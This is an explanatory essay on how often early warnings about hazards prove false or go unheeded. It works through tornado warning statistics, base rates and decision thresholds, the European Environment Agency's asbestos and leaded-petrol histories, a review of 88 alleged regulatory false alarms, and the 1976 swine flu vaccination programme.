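# How often early warnings prove false or go unheeded, and what that says about warnings on AI

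## What false alarms and missed hazards are, and how they are counted

An early warning is a public claim that an activity or technology is dangerous, made before anyone has established the harm. Scientists, doctors, campaigners and officials have issued such warnings about chemicals, medicines, foods, machines and epidemics, and researchers and company heads now issue them about artificial intelligence (AI). Some of the older warnings turned out right and others wrong. Does that record give a reason to discount warnings about AI?

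Several reviews of early warnings have counted different things. The European Environment Agency, a body of the European Union, collected histories of hazards whose early warnings authorities had ignored. A later review looked for the opposite mistake and found that only four of 88 alleged regulatory false alarms were genuine. Neither review measured the share of all warnings that prove false, because the first covered only ignored warnings of hazards and the second covered only alleged false alarms.

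### Four outcomes and three rates

Either someone warned or nobody did, and either the hazard was real or it was absent. That makes four outcomes.

| | Hazard real | Hazard absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone warned** | A: correct warning | B: false alarm |
| **Nobody warned** | C: missed hazard | D: justified silence |

A false alarm is a warning of a hazard that later evidence shows not to exist, whether or not anyone acted on it. People who talk about "the false alarm rate" may have any of three fractions in mind:

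- the share of warnings that were false, B / (A + B);
- the share of hazards that went without a warning, C / (A + C);
- the share of harmless activities that drew a warning, B / (B + D).

Each fraction uses a different pair of cells, so knowing one doesn't determine the others. Suppose a historian finds 100 old warnings and judges 40 of them false, so the share of false warnings is 40%. The number of hazards that struck with no warning could be 10 or 600, which would make the share of missed hazards 14% or 91%. The 40 false alarms could have come from 80 harmless activities or from 40,000, which would mean that half of all harmless activities drew a warning, or one in a thousand. Only a search for the missing cases can determine these shares, and cell D is the hardest to fill because few people write histories of harmless activities that drew no warning.

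The same table works for decisions if the rows become "authorities acted" and "authorities did not act". Cell B then holds regulatory false positives, where authorities acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with high confidence that it was absent. Cell C holds missed hazards in a wider sense, meaning real hazards that nobody acted on in time, whether or not anyone had warned of them. A correct warning that everyone ignored therefore belongs in cell A of the warnings table and cell C of the decisions table. Reviews of past warnings mix the two tables fairly often.

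### A worked case: tornado warnings in the United States

Weather forecasters keep better records of their errors than almost anyone else who issues warnings. In the United States, local National Weather Service offices issue a tornado warning when someone has sighted a tornado or radar indicates one (Congressional Research Service, *Tornadoes*, 2025). The service issued 3,014 of these warnings in 2025, according to its director, Ken Graham, in *From Vision to Value* (2026).

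*Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025), prepared for the Commerce Department's inspector general, gives the official definitions of success. The "false alarm ratio" is the proportion of a year's tornado warnings that no tornado followed. The "probability of detection" is roughly the proportion of tornadoes that the service warned about; the rest are missed hazards. The service aims for a false alarm ratio of at most 71% and a detection rate of at least 72%. It met the false-alarm goal in nine of the twelve fiscal years from 2011 to 2022, but has not met the detection goal since 2011. The dataset behind *Severe weather warnings tornadoes* (2024), from the service's parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), includes detection rates of 57%, 58% and 61% for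 years when the goal was 72%.

These figures can fill most of the table for a typical recent year. NOAA puts warnings at about 2,900 a year, and Bewley and colleagues put tornadoes at about 1,400. The table below uses a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm ratio of 71%. The 71% is the official ceiling, used in place of the actual ratio, which varied from year to year and was usually lower.

| | Tornado | No tornado |
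|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | about 840 | about 2,060 |
| **No warning** | about 560 | no agreed count |

Of the tornado warnings, 71% were false, and forecasters still missed 40% of tornadoes. Looking at only one of these figures could make the service seem alarmist or complacent.

These numbers are rough. The official detection rate is an average, across all tornadoes, of the share of each tornado's minutes on the ground that fell inside a warning's area and period. Many of the "missed" tornadoes therefore had a warning for part of their path. One warning can also cover two tornadoes, and one tornado can cross several warnings, so it is partly luck that 29% of 2,900 warnings and 60% of 1,400 tornadoes both come to about 840.

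The empty cell can be filled in more than one way. Graham also lists 23,434 severe thunderstorm warnings for 2025. If we crudely treat each one as a storm that produced no tornado and drew no tornado warning, about 8% of harmless storms drew a false alarm. If we instead count every hour at each of the service's 122 local offices, there are more than a million office-hours a year, nearly all of them quiet, and the share with a false alarm falls to about 0.2%. The two rates differ only because they define a harmless case differently, and a historian of chemical scares has to make an equally arbitrary choice.

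All of these rates also give every tornado equal weight. An average year had 1,400 tornadoes, about 1,170 of them in the two weakest of six classes and only 44 in the three strongest. Bewley and colleagues found that the service had met its goal for lead time, the minutes of notice before a tornado arrives, for the three strongest classes since 2008, but had missed it for tornadoes overall since 2011. A tally of warnings that counts a skin irritant and a lethal dust equally would hide the same sort of difference.

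The national figures are base rates. A base rate is the share of past cases in a defined group, called the reference class, that had a given outcome. Between 2017 and 2022 the false alarm ratio varied a good deal among local offices, even those with similar numbers of tornadoes, and Bewley and colleagues could not identify the source. A resident who discounts the local office's warnings by the national ratio of 71% may well be using the wrong reference class. This uncertainty arises even for one kind of event and one agency, with thousands of cases a year.

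### Why forecasters accept so many false alarms

Forecasters could lower the false alarm ratio by warning only when a tornado is already visible, but they don't because missing a tornado can do more harm than raising a false alarm.

Let C be the cost of taking protective action, L the loss that the action would avert if the hazard struck, and p the probability that it strikes. Acting costs C whatever happens. Doing nothing costs p × L on average. Acting is therefore cheaper whenever C < p × L, or

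p > C / L.

For a building firm with a crew on an open site, sending the crew to shelter might cost $5,000 in lost work and avert a $100,000 loss if a tornado came. The threshold for sheltering is then a 5% chance of a tornado (5,000 / 100,000), and a storm with a 10% chance is well above it. Over ten such storms, a firm that always shelters its crew loses $50,000 in work. On average, it averts $100,000 in losses, and nine of its ten alarms are false.

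A high share of false alarms does not by itself show that forecasters exaggerate, because they may warn at low probabilities. If they judge the odds correctly and warn whenever the probability exceeds 5%, up to 95% of their warnings can prove false in the long run. Such a low threshold is right when protection is a small burden and the harm is large. To show exaggeration, a critic would have to compare the forecasters' stated probabilities with how often the event followed, or show that their warnings prove true less often than the threshold allows.

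Because 71% of tornado warnings are false, the average warning carries about a 29% chance of a tornado. If that were the chance of a given building being hit, sheltering would be worthwhile for anyone who would avoid harm more than about three and a half times as great as the burden of sheltering. The chance of a tornado in the warned area hitting a particular building is much smaller, so the ratio of harm avoided to burden must be higher. For people whose lives are at stake and whose shelter is a few steps away, that ratio is very high.

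The service's history fits this account. In fiscal year 2005 it was missing its target for false alarms, and NOAA explained that a higher detection rate brought a higher false alarm ratio with the technology and methods of the time. NOAA added that emergency managers and the media, when surveyed, had found more false alarms "tolerable" in exchange for longer lead times and better accuracy.

After 2011 the tradeoff seems to have reversed, with detection and lead time declining while the false alarm ratio improved slightly. Bewley and colleagues could not determine the cause, but they cite a study by Harold Brooks and James Correia that tracks these measures from 1986 to 2016. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (2018) suggests that forecasters raised their threshold for issuing warnings to cut false alarms after the tornadoes of spring 2011, including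 the one in Joplin, Missouri. If that explanation is right, the higher threshold slightly improved the false alarm ratio but also meant that more tornadoes struck without a warning.

The formula treats each alarm as separate, but people remember earlier ones. If people learn from a run of false alarms to stay put, the next warning averts less, so L shrinks and the threshold rises. Bewley and colleagues found that the weather service has no data on how the public responds to its messages, which is partly why it is unclear how strong this effect is for tornadoes.

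In a grimmer example, contaminated drinking water killed seven people and made more than 2,000 ill in Walkerton, Ontario, in May 2000. Tests had been finding bacteria in the treated water for years, but neither operators nor regulators had made the necessary repairs. Most positive tests of this kind lead to no illness that anyone notices. These false alarms are one plausible reason why people stop reacting to the tests, but they did not justify neglecting the repairs.

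### Rare hazards and good tests

The share of alarms that are false depends on how common the hazard is, as well as on the choice of threshold. When the hazard is rare, most alarms are false even if the test is very good.

Suppose a regulator screens 10,000 substances, of which 10 are dangerous. The test catches 90% of dangerous substances and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. It therefore flags 9 dangerous substances and about 200 harmless ones, so 96% of its alarms are false. If 1,000 of the substances were dangerous instead, the same test would flag 900 dangerous substances and 180 harmless ones, and 17% of its alarms would be false.

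In general, if p is the base rate of real hazards, s the share of hazards that the test catches and f the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags, then the share of alarms that are true is

s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p)).

When p is small, harmless cases far outnumber dangerous ones, so f affects the chance that an alarm is true far more than s does. If one substance in a thousand is dangerous, this test would have to flag fewer than about 9 in every 10,000 harmless substances for an alarm to be more likely true than false, and few real tests have a false alarm rate that low.

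The usual remedy is a second test. If the regulator retests the 209 flagged substances with a test of the same quality, whose errors are unrelated to those of the first, about 8 dangerous substances and 4 harmless ones remain flagged. The false share drops from 96% to about a third, but the regulator now misses almost two of the ten dangerous substances instead of one. Early warnings often work like the first screen, picking out candidates for a closer look. If the closer look clears most of them, the screen has worked as intended, and a critic who later lists the cleared cases as embarrassments has misread it. This defends people who said "look into this" much better than people who said "this will kill millions" on the basis of a first screen.

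The formula also needs a value for p. Researchers can estimate it for well-studied kinds of hazard, but for a technology without close precedent the estimate is mostly judgment, which makes the expected share of false alarms just as uncertain.

### Which error to prefer

The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette (2017) argues in *Mischaracterizing Uncertainty in Environmental-Health Sciences* that when evidence is thin and investigators cannot reduce both false positives and false negatives at once, the error they should try harder to avoid depends on what the science is for. In pure science, a false positive adds a falsehood to the body of knowledge, but nobody's safety depends on the result, so researchers do better to minimise false positives. In science that affects people's welfare, a false negative leaves people exposed to harm. She reasons that protecting people from serious harm matters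 more than protecting them from a purely intellectual mistake, so researchers in this kind of science should typically minimise false negatives.

Shrader-Frechette's main case is diesel exhaust. The International Agency for Research on Cancer called it "probably carcinogenic to humans" in 1989 and a known carcinogen in 2012. California began tightening its diesel rules in 1993, 19 years before that second classification, and she reports that concentrations of diesel particles there fell by 68% between 1990 and 2012 while diesel traffic grew by 81%. The US Environmental Protection Agency still described the cancer risk as uncertain in 2017. The case is good evidence that waiting for more proof does harm, but weaker evidence for her rule about uncertainty, because by her own account the diesel risk was well measured and officials wrongly described it as uncertain. She also warns of the reverse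 mistake, in which experts present a deeply uncertain threat as well understood and manageable. Her example is the claim that scientists could reliably assess the safety of a nuclear waste store over a million years.

Shrader-Frechette's argument is weakest where it treats a false positive as a "purely intellectual mistake", or what she calls epistemic error, because a false positive in welfare-related science can also hurt people. A regulator who bans a useful medicine over a risk that isn't there harms the patients who needed it. In terms of the threshold above, her rule follows when C is small relative to L, as it probably was with diesel filters, but fails when C is large, an exception she allows for by writing "typically".

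Studies can produce more false alarms than missed hazards even when their design looks biased towards missing hazards. Researchers commonly accept a 5% chance of finding an effect that isn't there and a 20% chance of missing one that is. If 100 of 1,000 substances are dangerous, studies with those odds would catch 80, miss 20, and wrongly flag 45 of the 900 harmless ones. So 36% of the findings of harm would be false, against about 2% of the findings of safety. Critics could correctly say both that these studies miss a fifth of hazards and that more than a third of their alarms are false.

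Under the precautionary principle, policymakers need not wait for proof before acting against a serious suspected harm. A well-known version, in the Rio Declaration adopted by a United Nations conference in 1992, covers threats of serious or irreversible damage. The principle doesn't settle how much suspicion is enough (p) or how much the action may cost (C), which are what people actually disagree about. Anyone who follows it should expect to act on some hazards that later turn out not to exist.

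### False warnings and inflated warnings

The four cells do not capture another kind of error, the inflated warning. A warning is inflated if its author claims that a hazard is more likely or more harmful than the evidence supports, even if the hazard is real.

A warning can be inflated or false without being both. If the evidence supports a 30% chance of a tornado, a forecaster who announces 30% has not inflated the warning, even though no tornado follows seven times in ten. A forecaster who announces 90% on the same evidence has inflated it, even on the three days in ten when a tornado comes. With longer-term hazards, the usual outcome is probably mixed. For example, someone warns that a chemical will cause an epidemic of cancer, and decades later it turns out to cause a small number of cases among people who handled it at work. The hazard was real, so the warning was not a false alarm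 by the definition above. Whether it was inflated depends on what its author claimed and what the evidence supported at the time.

Inflated warnings are much harder to count than false ones. To judge whether a warning was false, a reviewer needs to know how things turned out. Judging inflation requires the original wording, with some indication of how likely and how large the harm was supposed to be, and the reviewer must then work out what a careful person could have concluded at the time. Many public warnings give no numbers. "Could cause cancer" is compatible with almost any outcome, so two reviewers can score it differently in good faith. People who distrust warnings about AI mostly suspect inflation, and a review that records only whether past hazards proved real is evidence about false alarms, which bears on that suspicion only indirectly.

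## The European Environment Agency's histories of ignored warnings

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects histories of hazards that people had warned about long before governments acted. The Agency, which supplies environmental information to European policymakers, published the book while the European Union and the United States were quarrelling over the precautionary principle. David Gee, a member of its staff, started the project. He had worked for trade unions and environmental groups since the 1970s and was a former director of Friends of the Earth. Poul Harremoës, an environmental engineer at the Technical University of Denmark, chaired the team of seven editors.

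The 14 case studies range from overfishing and X-rays to asbestos, ozone-depleting gases and mad cow disease. The editors picked them from well-known hazards whose effects scientists by then understood well enough to judge how governments had handled them. They asked each author when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators and others did or failed to do, what losses resulted and who bore them, and what lessons follow.

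Most of the authors, who worked unpaid, had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, who wrote about ozone, had discovered the ozone hole, and two others worked for Greenpeace's research laboratories. The editors raised this themselves, and answered that they would not have approached anyone who hadn't already studied the case extensively and that they expected respected scientists to be as objective as possible. The authors' involvement probably matters little for dates and documents, which others can check, but it matters more for deciding which old statement counts as the first "credible" warning and who deserves the blame.

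The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) added 20 case studies: nine on health hazards, six on ecosystems and five on "emerging issues" such as mobile phones and nanotechnology. Gee and his co-editors chose the topics with help from an advisory board, members of the Agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of researchers in occupational and environmental health.

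### Asbestos, 1898 to 1999

Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* traces the first warning to Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector. In 1898, about 20 years after large-scale mining began, she listed asbestos work among four dusty trades that were demonstrably dangerous to health. A government doctor had seen sharp, jagged particles in the dust under a microscope, and other doctors had blamed the work for cases of lung damage. A year later, the London doctor Montague Murray saw a 33-year-old man who had worked with asbestos for 14 years. The man said ten people had been working in his room when he started, and he was the only one still alive.

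Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but he added that factories now took more care over dust, so the disease was less likely than before. The inquiry did not recognise asbestos as a cause of industrial disease, and nobody checked the patient's story about his nine colleagues. In the same year a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work, but his report had little effect. Britain's Factory Department looked again in 1912 and 1917 and found too little evidence for further action. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada had seen enough evidence to refuse cover to asbestos workers.

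In 1930, two British inspectors published the first health study of asbestos workers. It found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in a quarter of 363 workers and in two-thirds of those with 20 years or more in the job. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and the authorities had brought just two prosecutions under them by 1968.

Strong evidence that asbestos caused cancer came later. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that long-serving workers at one factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer; the company's directors had tried to suppress the finding. In 1960 researchers in South Africa published 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare and usually fatal cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. All but two of the patients had been exposed to asbestos, some as children playing on waste dumps. By 1964 most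 experts accepted that asbestos caused the disease. In 1967 *The Lancet*, a British medical journal, still called it "ludicrous to outlaw" all uses of asbestos, arguing that the material could save more lives than it endangered. Britain decided on a complete ban in 1998, and the European Union followed in 1999.

Murray's 1906 argument proved durable because asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear. By the time anyone can measure the harm from a given level of dust, factories have become cleaner and their owners can again say that the danger is past. Gee and Greenberg also describe a "pensioners' party fallacy". When Gee visited asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union safety adviser, workers pointed to the healthy retired colleagues who came to the annual party, overlooking those who had died. Deane had already explained this error in her 1898 report.

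In 2001 asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in the United Kingdom, and researchers expected 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in western Europe over the next 35 years. Gee and Greenberg put the cost of asbestos cancers at €400 billion, using the higher figure and valuing each life at €1 million. The cost of delay is smaller, because earlier action would not have prevented every death. A Dutch study comes closer to measuring the effect of delay. It estimated that a ban in 1965, instead of 1993, would have spared the Netherlands some 34,000 victims, compared with the 52,600 that the government expected between 1969 and 2030. The study was done for Greenpeace, so its figure needs some caution.

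The hundred years between Deane's report and the ban also overstate how long people ignored what they knew. Deane warned about lung damage from dust, which justified ventilation and medical surveys rather than a ban. The editors class mesothelioma before 1959 as a case of "ignorance", a harm that nobody had yet foreseen. There were two separate delays, each bad in itself. The first dust controls came 33 years after her report, and the British ban came 34 years after experts agreed about mesothelioma.

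### Lead in petrol, 1922 to 1995

In the early 1920s General Motors wanted a fuel additive to stop its new engine from "knocking", or igniting petrol too early. Its chief chemist, Thomas Midgley, chose a lead compound. Physicians had known since Roman times that lead harmed the mind. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (Needleman and Gee) reports that the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 of a "serious menace to the public health", because lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked the company about this, Midgley replied that it had considered the question very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". He was still confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect.

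In late 1924 five workers at a New Jersey plant that made the lead additive for petrol died within days of one another, and 35 more had severe neurological symptoms. New York State banned leaded petrol, and the Surgeon General called a conference for May 1925. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, told the conference that poisoning would develop so slowly that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use "before the public and the government awakens to the situation". Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on lead, asked how anyone could control a whole country as they might a factory.

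The industry's speakers answered that leaded petrol was essential to American progress, that all innovation involved risk, that the dead workers had been careless, and that people in the street faced quite different conditions. Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist speaking for the industry, cited the lack of evidence that the public was at risk. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, argued that 27 months of sales should have produced some poisonings if the product were dangerous. Midgley had promoted alcohol as an anti-knock fuel in 1921, but after his company began investing in lead, he and his superior denied that any alternative existed.

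After the conference a committee of scientists spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. They found "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, but warned that longer exposure might still cause disease and urged the government to continue the research. A study so small and short could hardly have shown more, and the committee's caveats were sensible. The worse failure was that the Public Health Service never did the further research, and for 40 years the Ethyl Corporation and General Motors carried out and paid for all studies of the additive.

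During those years Kehoe found lead in workers who did not handle the additive, and then in farmers outside Mexico City, and concluded that such levels were natural and harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that they were merely typical. He and his colleagues showed that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. US regulators ordered a phased reduction in 1973, and leaded petrol disappeared from American pumps in 1995. Another motive besides health was that lead ruins catalytic converters. General Motors had announced in 1970 that it would fit them, and Germany later backed unleaded petrol in Europe because it wanted converters to protect its forests.

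Needleman and Gee put the delay at 50 to 70 years. The average American child's blood lead level fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 2.0 in 2000. They cite an estimate that the associated gain of five or six IQ points is worth $100 billion to $300 billion for each year's births. Manufacturers also removed lead from food-can solder and household paint during that period, so those changes account for some of the gain. Herbert Needleman was himself a party to the dispute. His 1979 study linked lead in children's milk teeth to lower IQ, and the industry attacked him personally for it.

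### The twelve lessons

The first volume draws twelve lessons from its cases. The European Environment Agency acknowledged that the initial framework came from an earlier European project on technological risk, so the editors were partly testing ideas they already held.

Four of the lessons concern knowledge: admitting ignorance as well as measurable risk, paying for long-term monitoring, looking for blind spots, and removing barriers between disciplines. Under the next five, regulators appraising a technology should examine how people use it in practice, question its claimed benefits as well as its risks, compare it with alternatives, listen to lay people with local knowledge, and take account of different groups' values. Under the last three, governments should keep regulators independent of interested parties, remove institutional obstacles to action, and avoid "paralysis by analysis"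 when there are reasonable grounds for concern.

The two histories illustrate several of these lessons. The British rules of 1931 neglected the people who installed and used asbestos, who were often at greater risk than those who made it. The 1925 conference did not examine alternatives to lead, though the Surgeon General had meant to spend two or three days on them. But the lessons don't settle how strong a suspicion has to be before a government acts. The editors called that a political decision that depends on the consequences of being wrong in either direction, and accepted that too much precaution can deprive society of useful innovations and lines of research.

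### The search for needless precaution

The first volume's editors wrote that its cases were "all about 'false negatives'", meaning missed hazards. They also wanted to include some regulatory false positives, so they invited industry representatives to submit examples and discussed these in some detail, but "no suitable examples emerged". Some people had recommended *Facts versus fears* (1998), an American publication describing about 25 alleged false alarms. The European Environment Agency offered to print the strongest half dozen. By its account, those who had recommended the examples did not accept the offer, because a closer look showed that the examples were not robust enough. The editors mentioned two other possible false positives, the ban on dumping sewage sludge in the North Sea and the "millennium bug" in computers, but did not examine either.

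This is only weak evidence that needless precaution is rare. The editors did not say how many representatives they had asked or what standard an example had to meet, and companies had little incentive to do research for a book about industrial hazards. It is also hard to prove that a ban was needless, because people are no longer exposed to the substance and researchers may lose interest in it. The term "false negatives" also does not describe every chapter well, since one covers growth hormones in beef, which the European Union had banned and whose risks were still in dispute.

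By 2013 the Agency described false positives as an "acknowledged gap" in the first volume and gave filling it as one of four reasons for a second. The others were to cover long-known hazards the first had left out, such as lead and tobacco smoke, to consider new technologies, and to ask how precaution could help with problems that affect many systems at once. Critics had long claimed that the precautionary principle would lead to many regulatory false positives. Hansen and Tickner tested that claim on 88 alleged cases in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* and argued that regulators need to learn from both false positives and false negatives.

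### What can be learned from cases chosen by outcome

The editors defended their original choice on practical grounds. They wrote that agreeing on the history of an accepted hazard such as asbestos is difficult, but easier than agreeing on a live controversy such as climate change or mobile phones. This is a good answer for their purpose, because anyone who wants to know how governments come to ignore correct warnings has to study cases in which they did.

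In the agency's histories, Murray in 1906, Midgley in 1922 and Hayhurst in 1925 all treated a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety, though nobody had seriously looked for harm. Similar mistakes in different industries and decades suggest a common weakness in how people respond to slow hazards. The cases also show that a well-founded warning can go unheeded for decades, so official inaction is poor evidence that a warning was wrong.

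The delays in the first volume range from three years, between the 1974 warning about ozone-depleting gases and the US ban on them in aerosols, to the century that the editors count for asbestos. They are probably longer than the delays that follow correct warnings in general, because a book about late lessons was less likely to include hazards that governments dealt with promptly.

The collection cannot show how often warnings are right, since the editors could have published the same 14 histories whether 50% or 1% of equally credible warnings were right. They called false positives the "smaller but commonly feared risk", which may be true but does not follow from their cases.

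For the same reason, the histories can't show what distinguishes a true warning from a false one. Companies with money at stake denied the dangers of both asbestos and lead. How strongly such a denial suggests a real hazard depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the denial is if the hazard is real than if it is imaginary. If companies deny 95% of real hazards and 90% of imaginary ones, the ratio is barely above 1 and a denial is almost worthless as evidence. The histories give some idea of how often companies deny real hazards, but not of how often they deny imaginary ones.

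The histories also contain little about exaggerated warnings. None of the four questions was whether the first warning matched the evidence available at the time. Henderson told the 1925 conference that lead was as serious a menace to public health as infectious disease. He was right that leaded petrol would do widespread, gradual harm, but Needleman and Gee call him prescient without examining whether the evidence in 1925 supported so strong a comparison.

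A few chapters of the second volume were written before the outcomes were known. The European Environment Agency listed genetically modified products, nanotechnology, bisphenol A, new pesticides and mobile phones as cases of "potential yet contested harm". It had also issued warnings about mobile phones and head cancers in 2007, 2009 and 2011. These warnings are a fairer test than asbestos or lead because they were not picked for their outcome, and later reviewers can score them. But five topics chosen because they worried the editors are far too few for a base rate.

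## The search for regulatory false alarms: 88 alleged, four confirmed

Steffen Foss Hansen began collecting cases of needless precaution for a 2004 master's thesis at Roskilde University in Denmark. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) reported that only four of 88 alleged regulatory false positives were real. Hansen and Tickner described the study again in 2013 for the European Environment Agency's second volume.

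### A two-part test

A case counted as a regulatory false positive only if officials had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence indicated, with at least "high confidence", that the risk was absent. The phrase comes from a scale used by climate scientists, on which high confidence means 67–95%. Bans, restrictions and compulsory labels count as official action, but deciding to study the risk further or adding a substance to a list of chemicals of concern does not.

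Both conditions keep the number down. The first excludes every scare that led to no government action, even if it alarmed the public or drove a company to withdraw a product. The second requires evidence that a substance is harmless, which is hard to get. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its class "probably not carcinogenic to humans". If experts are 60% sure that a chemical is harmless, a ban on it counts as undecided.

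To find candidates, the authors searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation", "health scares" and "false alarms", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They then checked what scientists currently thought about each case, looking first to international bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO), then to national ones such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and Britain's Royal Society, and finally to individual journal papers. They tended to accept a case as a false positive if the expert bodies agreed that there was no risk, and to reject it if the bodies disagreed, unless most scientists in the field accepted an explanation for the disagreement.

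This procedure has the advantage of not relying on the authors' own judgments about toxicology. But it also means that a single dissenting panel could keep a case off the list of false positives.

### Where the 88 cases came from

Four works by critics of regulation supplied 51 of the 88 cases. *Facts versus fears*, the American publication whose best examples the European Environment Agency had offered to print, is a source for 28. Steven Milloy's *Junk Science Judo* is a source for 15, and books by Aaron Wildavsky and Allan Mazur for seven each. Some cases appear in more than one of the four.

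In the introduction to *Facts Versus Fears: A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (1997), the American Council on Science and Health promises to show how activists, regulators, parts of the media and a few scientists outside the mainstream had manipulated the public. It names acceptance of the precautionary principle as a common theme of the scares. The Council picked scares that had drawn wide attention and run their course, so it left out breast implants, which were still in dispute.

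The 88 cases are therefore a sample of accusations that people had worried or regulated needlessly, not a sample of warnings. Such books would seldom include a warning that everyone came to accept, or a needless rule that no critic had noticed. Four of the 88 accusations, or about 5%, passed the two-part test.

Many of the critics had also made a different accusation from the one Hansen and Tickner tested. The American Council on Science and Health wrote that in some of its cases "a very small risk was exaggerated", and that consumers sometimes shrugged off their fears after an initial panic. A warning that exaggerates a small risk is still about a real hazard, so it fails the second condition even if the critic is right. A panic that consumers shrugged off may never have led to regulation. Hansen and Tickner accepted two of the Council's 28 cases as false positives.

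### How the cases divide

Hansen and Tickner sorted the rejected cases into five categories. Counting the entries in their full list gives these totals:

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Undecided ("the jury is still out") | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
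| Critic defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Acid rain shows that a risk can count as "real" even if it does little harm. Wildavsky and other critics had written that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests, crops, lakes or human health. In 1996 a federal research programme reported that most forests had no known damage, but that acid deposition had harmed some very sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern United States. This is good evidence against the claim that acid rain did no harm. But a campaigner who had predicted dying forests across the whole country would also have been counted as warning of a "real risk", so we can't use the category to judge whether a warning was inflated.

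Most expert reviews of mobile phones had found no harm from less than ten years of use but could not rule out effects from longer use, and a few small studies had found slightly more brain tumours of certain types among long-term users. Such undecided cases form the largest group. Some may since have turned out to be clearly false positives and others real risks, so the figure of four reflects what scientists had settled at the time of the search.

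The vaccine case began in 1998 with a study of 12 children that suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Large studies later found no link, and ten of the researchers withdrew that interpretation in 2004. Health agencies had recommended the vaccine throughout, so this was not a regulatory false positive. It was still a false alarm, and it caused vaccination rates in the United Kingdom to fall. The figure of four leaves out this case, so it is too low for estimating how often warnings are false.

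Critics of nuclear policy argued that the United States had stopped building reactors out of excessive fear after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Hansen and Tickner reply that these critics considered only accidents and radiation leaks, and ignored waste and cost. Utilities had ordered just 11 reactors between 1975 and 1978, before the accident. Hansen and Tickner add that the government never imposed a formal ban, so they could equally have classified the case under alarms without regulation.

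Nitrites protect cured meat against botulism, a rare but often fatal form of food poisoning, but they can also react to form substances that cause cancer. American regulators decided against a ban. In 1978 they required bacon makers to use less nitrite and to add a form of vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon had no measurable amounts of the carcinogens. Hansen and Tickner fairly call this good management of two risks, though critics had called it an unfounded scare.

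### Swine flu, 1976

In January 1976 influenza broke out at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, and one recruit died after an overnight march. The Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that four men, including the one who died, had a virus resembling the 1918 strain, which had killed about half a million Americans. Blood tests indicated that the virus had passed from person to person among more than 200 recruits.

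CDC director David Sencer recommended vaccinating the whole country. Sencer and Millar (2006) listed the reasons in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*. Nobody under 50 had antibodies to the new strain, and the CDC had found it early enough to make a vaccine before the next flu season. The decision was also urgent because manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters, after which production could not have restarted for several months.

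The two previous new flu strains had each caused a pandemic. *The Swine Flu Program* (Staats, 1977), a report by the head of Congress's audit office, puts the extra American deaths at 69,800 in 1957–58 and 27,500 in 1968–69. Influenza specialists also theorized that pandemics came every 11 years and that old strains returned after about 60 years. Both theories suggested that a pandemic would come soon.

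On cost alone, vaccinating made sense even if a pandemic was unlikely. Congress provided $135 million, and the 1968 pandemic had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have averted half of a loss that size, the money was worth spending at any probability of a pandemic above about 7% (135 / 1,950). Sencer made the same point in his memo to the health secretary, writing that "the Administration can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". However, the calculation leaves out side effects and any option other than vaccinating at once or doing nothing.

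One of the CDC's advisers had proposed making the vaccine but storing it until the virus began to spread. Sencer and a few other committee members rejected this because distribution would take too long. In 1957, health workers had given only about a quarter of the doses before massive outbreaks began. There was also some evidence that the virus was mild. British researchers gave it to six volunteers, saw only minor symptoms in four of them, and judged a pandemic very unlikely. The scientists running the American programme knew of this result.

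Vaccination started in October, after long arguments over who would pay if the vaccine harmed anyone. It reached more than 40 million people in about ten weeks (45 million, according to Sencer and Millar). Doctors then began reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse and sometimes kill, among vaccinated people. By mid-December the CDC had reports of 107 cases of the syndrome, six of them fatal. The rate was one in 100,000 to 200,000 among vaccinated people and less than one in a million among the unvaccinated. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December and never resumed mass vaccination.

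*Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* cites an estimate of about ten extra cases per million vaccinations, which would make 400 to 450 cases in all. If 3% to 10% of these patients died, as is usual for the syndrome, the vaccine killed between 12 and 45 people.

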